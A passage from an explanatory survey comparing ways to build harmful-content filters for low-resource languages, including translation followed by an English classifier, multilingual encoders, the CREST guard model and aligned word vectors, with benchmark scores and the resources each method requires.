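| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 |
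| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Bell and colleagues count translation as the winner in 13 of these 16 languages. But in the last six rows both methods score below 0.5, which is worse than chance, so translation's four wins there mean little. It is odd for so many scores to be below chance, and all five Indian-language tests come from the same dataset, so there may be a problem with the labels. If they were reversed, for example, the four wins would become losses. In the ten languages where both methods beat chance, translation won nine times and lost only in Arabic.

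Translation did less well against classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test. In seven such comparisons, it scored much higher in Amharic (0.99 to 0.88), slightly higher in German and Turkish, about the same in French and Italian, and lower in Spanish and Russian. The almost perfect Amharic score is hard to believe because the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote very poor answers in African languages in the AfriGuard tests.

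The comparison is also somewhat biased toward translation because Bell and colleagues chose the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, which an engineer without labels couldn't do. With one fixed classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although they again picked the best translation system for each language.

**When translation helps.** The benefit of translating grew with the amount of web text in the language and with the estimated quality of the translations. This trend is plausible, since a classifier can't detect a threat that the translator has garbled. However, apart from Amharic, the six languages with the least text are the same six that scored below chance, so these data are weak evidence for the trend in low-resource languages, where engineers most need to know whether it holds.

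A language model may also refuse to translate abuse. Llama did this most often in Thai. Extra training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language, and the retrained model translated every previously refused text that annotators checked. The AUROC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, and sometimes fell in the others. A simpler fix might be to flag any text the model refuses to translate, though this would also catch people who quote an insult to complain about it.

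In six of the seven lower-resource languages, translating the text into English and running an ordinary English classifier was more accurate than asking the language model Llama whether the text was toxic, either in the original language or in English.

**How many languages have good enough translation.** Alastruey and colleagues estimate that their largest model conveys the core meaning of most sentences when translating into English from about 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB. Both models meet the team's higher standard, "good", for only about 130 languages. The team extrapolated these figures from Bible translations using an automatic quality measure, so the numbers for chat messages are probably lower.

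Alastruey and colleagues compared automatic measures of translation quality with human judgments and found that the measures scored translations too highly when only the key word was wrong, as when a Swedish sentence about cucumbers became one about tomatoes. This matters for filters because, if the key word is a slur, a translation can score well and still hide the abuse. However, a good translator can use context to recognise a harmless exclamation, which a word map cannot do.

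### Translating the English training data instead

The engineer can also translate the labelled English texts into the target language and train a classifier on the translations. Translation then happens once, before deployment, so the classifier can be small and fast.

The drawback is that translation systems are worse at translating into rare languages than from them. Alastruey and colleagues tested translation from English into 1,560 languages. Output was close to random for all but the best 300 to 400 languages with other systems, and for all but the best 1,200 or so with their own models. Even output that is better than random can be poor training data. For a language with little text, translating the messages into English is probably safer.

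One way around this is to translate the training data only into major languages and rely on a multilingual encoder to extend the classifier to languages it represents similarly. Bansal and Mishra built a guard model this way in *CREST* (2025). Using XLM-R, which covers 100 languages, they computed an average vector for each language from translations of the same harmful prompts. They clustered the languages into eight groups by these vectors and picked one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in total including English. They then translated 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 and fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13.

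Training on the target language made little difference. A model trained on Assamese translations scored 84.7 F1 on Assamese tests, and one trained on Hindi translations scored 83.9. On Sindhi tests, the Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one, at 86.1 to 85.6. Training on a related language helped in these tests but was not necessary. A Chinese-trained model averaged 82.7 across six Indian languages, compared with 86.3 for a Hindi-trained one.

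### CREST in languages it had no labels for

Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on machine translations of six English safety benchmarks in 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13. The table gives F1 scores for the larger version, averaged over the six benchmarks and for JBB-Behaviors alone:

| Language | Average of six benchmarks | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 78.1 |
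| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The averages are all within 4 points of the English one, but they can overstate how well the filter transfers. Some of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. JBB-Behaviors is more demanding because half of its requests are harmless ones on similar topics. Flagging everything would score about 67 on it, and CREST scores between 69 and 78 in the 11 languages. The smaller version scores between 62 and 73, so in some languages it is no better than flagging everything.

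Results on XSTest also suggest that, as with the English probes, the transfer looks good only when the harmless texts don't resemble the harmful ones. CREST's F1 there was 67 for the smaller version and 70 for the larger one, while flagging everything in the original English set would score about 62.

The training data and most of the test data were machine translations, so CREST was trained and tested on little naturally written text. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset built around local norms, the larger version scored 57 and the smaller one 69, while the best competing guard model scored 77. Bansal and Mishra see this result as a sign of the gap between translated and natural text. CREST did better on IndicSafe, a dataset of safety annotations from India, with scores of 80 and 82.

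*IndicGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a guard model trained on Indian languages. In languages without training labels, the model's macro-F1 for user prompts ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. Performance transferred less well for culturally specific content.

A long list of supported languages is weak evidence that a guard model works in them. According to Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, and both rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Yet Qwen3Guard was one of the weaker models in UbuntuGuard's African languages. A model may also not handle every way of writing a language it supports. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that existing work on multilingual guards doesn't directly study Bangla in Latin letters, Bangla mixed with English, or regional Bangla.

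### What each route needs

OmniTOX looks for toxic language, while CREST mainly looks for dangerous requests and responses. Nobody seems to have tested encoders, translation, guard models and aligned word vectors on the same harmful texts in a low-resource language, so their scores can't be compared directly. Their requirements can:

| | Aligned word vectors | OmniTOX | Translate, then classify | CREST |
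|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel text | None | Needed to train the encoder | Usually needed to train the translator | Needed for the translators that prepared its training data |
| Dictionary | A few hundred to a few thousand word pairs | None from the engineer | None | None |
| Raw text from the engineer | At least millions of words | None | None | None |
| Computing for each message | Word lookups and an average | One pass through an encoder with 1.5 billion parameters | Writing out a full translation, often with a model of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then classifying it | One pass through a model with 279 or 560 million parameters |
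| Languages covered | Any with enough text | More than 1,600 | About 440 passably, 130 well | 100 |
| Languages tested for harm | A few, all with plenty of text | 30 | 17 | 24 in the main tests |

OmniSONAR is the obvious first choice for a language it covers. It needs no dictionary or collection of raw text, and training the classifier takes about five minutes once the vectors are ready. Translation is a good second choice where its quality is high, and it lets a moderator who doesn't speak the language read the messages. CREST is convenient if the engineer wants a finished filter for dangerous requests, but it relies on XLM-R, whose 100 languages don't include Yoruba, Igbo or Zulu.

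### Where aligned word vectors could still be useful

**Languages outside every encoder.** About 7,000 languages exist and OmniSONAR trained on some 4,200 varieties, which leaves many languages out. Most of these probably also have too little text to train good word vectors. In the English–English experiment, even frequent words needed a million sentences before they all aligned correctly, and a language with that much text usually has a Bible translation or a dictionary that an encoder's developers can use.

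The more promising cases are ways of writing that people use constantly but that are missing from standard text collections, such as Bangla in Latin letters or the slang of a particular city. An encoder that nominally covers the language may still handle such writing badly. The operator of a chat service might have millions of these messages and could train word vectors on them.

Even then, the engineer could use several thousand translated messages to fine-tune an encoder instead of fitting a rotation, with the same teacher–student method as OmniSONAR. Janeiro and colleagues needed 48 large graphics processors for about a day to add thousands of language varieties, and adding one should take much less computing. Word vectors would mainly be useful to a project that can get a word list but not the translated messages.

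A filter can run on a very small device if it is linear and averages word vectors. The device then stores only a list of words with their fixed scores and doesn't need the vectors or the map. A list of 100,000 words would take less than 2 megabytes, and an old phone could score a message almost instantly.

Janeiro and colleagues also trained smaller versions of OmniSONAR, with as few as 39 million parameters, which would take about 39 megabytes at one byte per parameter. A classifier trained on the full model's vectors also works on the smaller versions' vectors, because all the versions share the same space. The smallest version gets 2.7% of sentence searches wrong in the 200 base languages, compared with 0.65% for the full model. When the candidates include near-copies with small changes in meaning, its error rate rises to 16.4%, compared with 6.1% for the full model.

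The small versions were trained only on the 200 base languages, so word vectors may still be useful on small devices for other languages. But an engineer could also use OmniTOX on a large computer to score every word in the vocabulary, then put that list on the device. Nobody seems to have compared such a list with one made from word vectors. Either list would suit a first check better than a final decision.

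An organisation that can't send private messages to a commercial translation service can still use the other methods. NLLB and the smaller version of CREST are free to download, and the organisation can run them on its own computers.

Specialised vocabulary is a better reason to train new vectors. If members of a forum use an ordinary word as a code for a weapon or an ethnic group, an encoder will probably represent it by its usual meaning. Vectors trained on the forum's posts would place the word near the words it appears with there, and the map might then put it close to the English words for the same thing. But few private collections are as large as the ones Arango and colleagues used for their hate-specific vectors. If the collection is smaller, a speaker who knows the code could add the word to a list instead.
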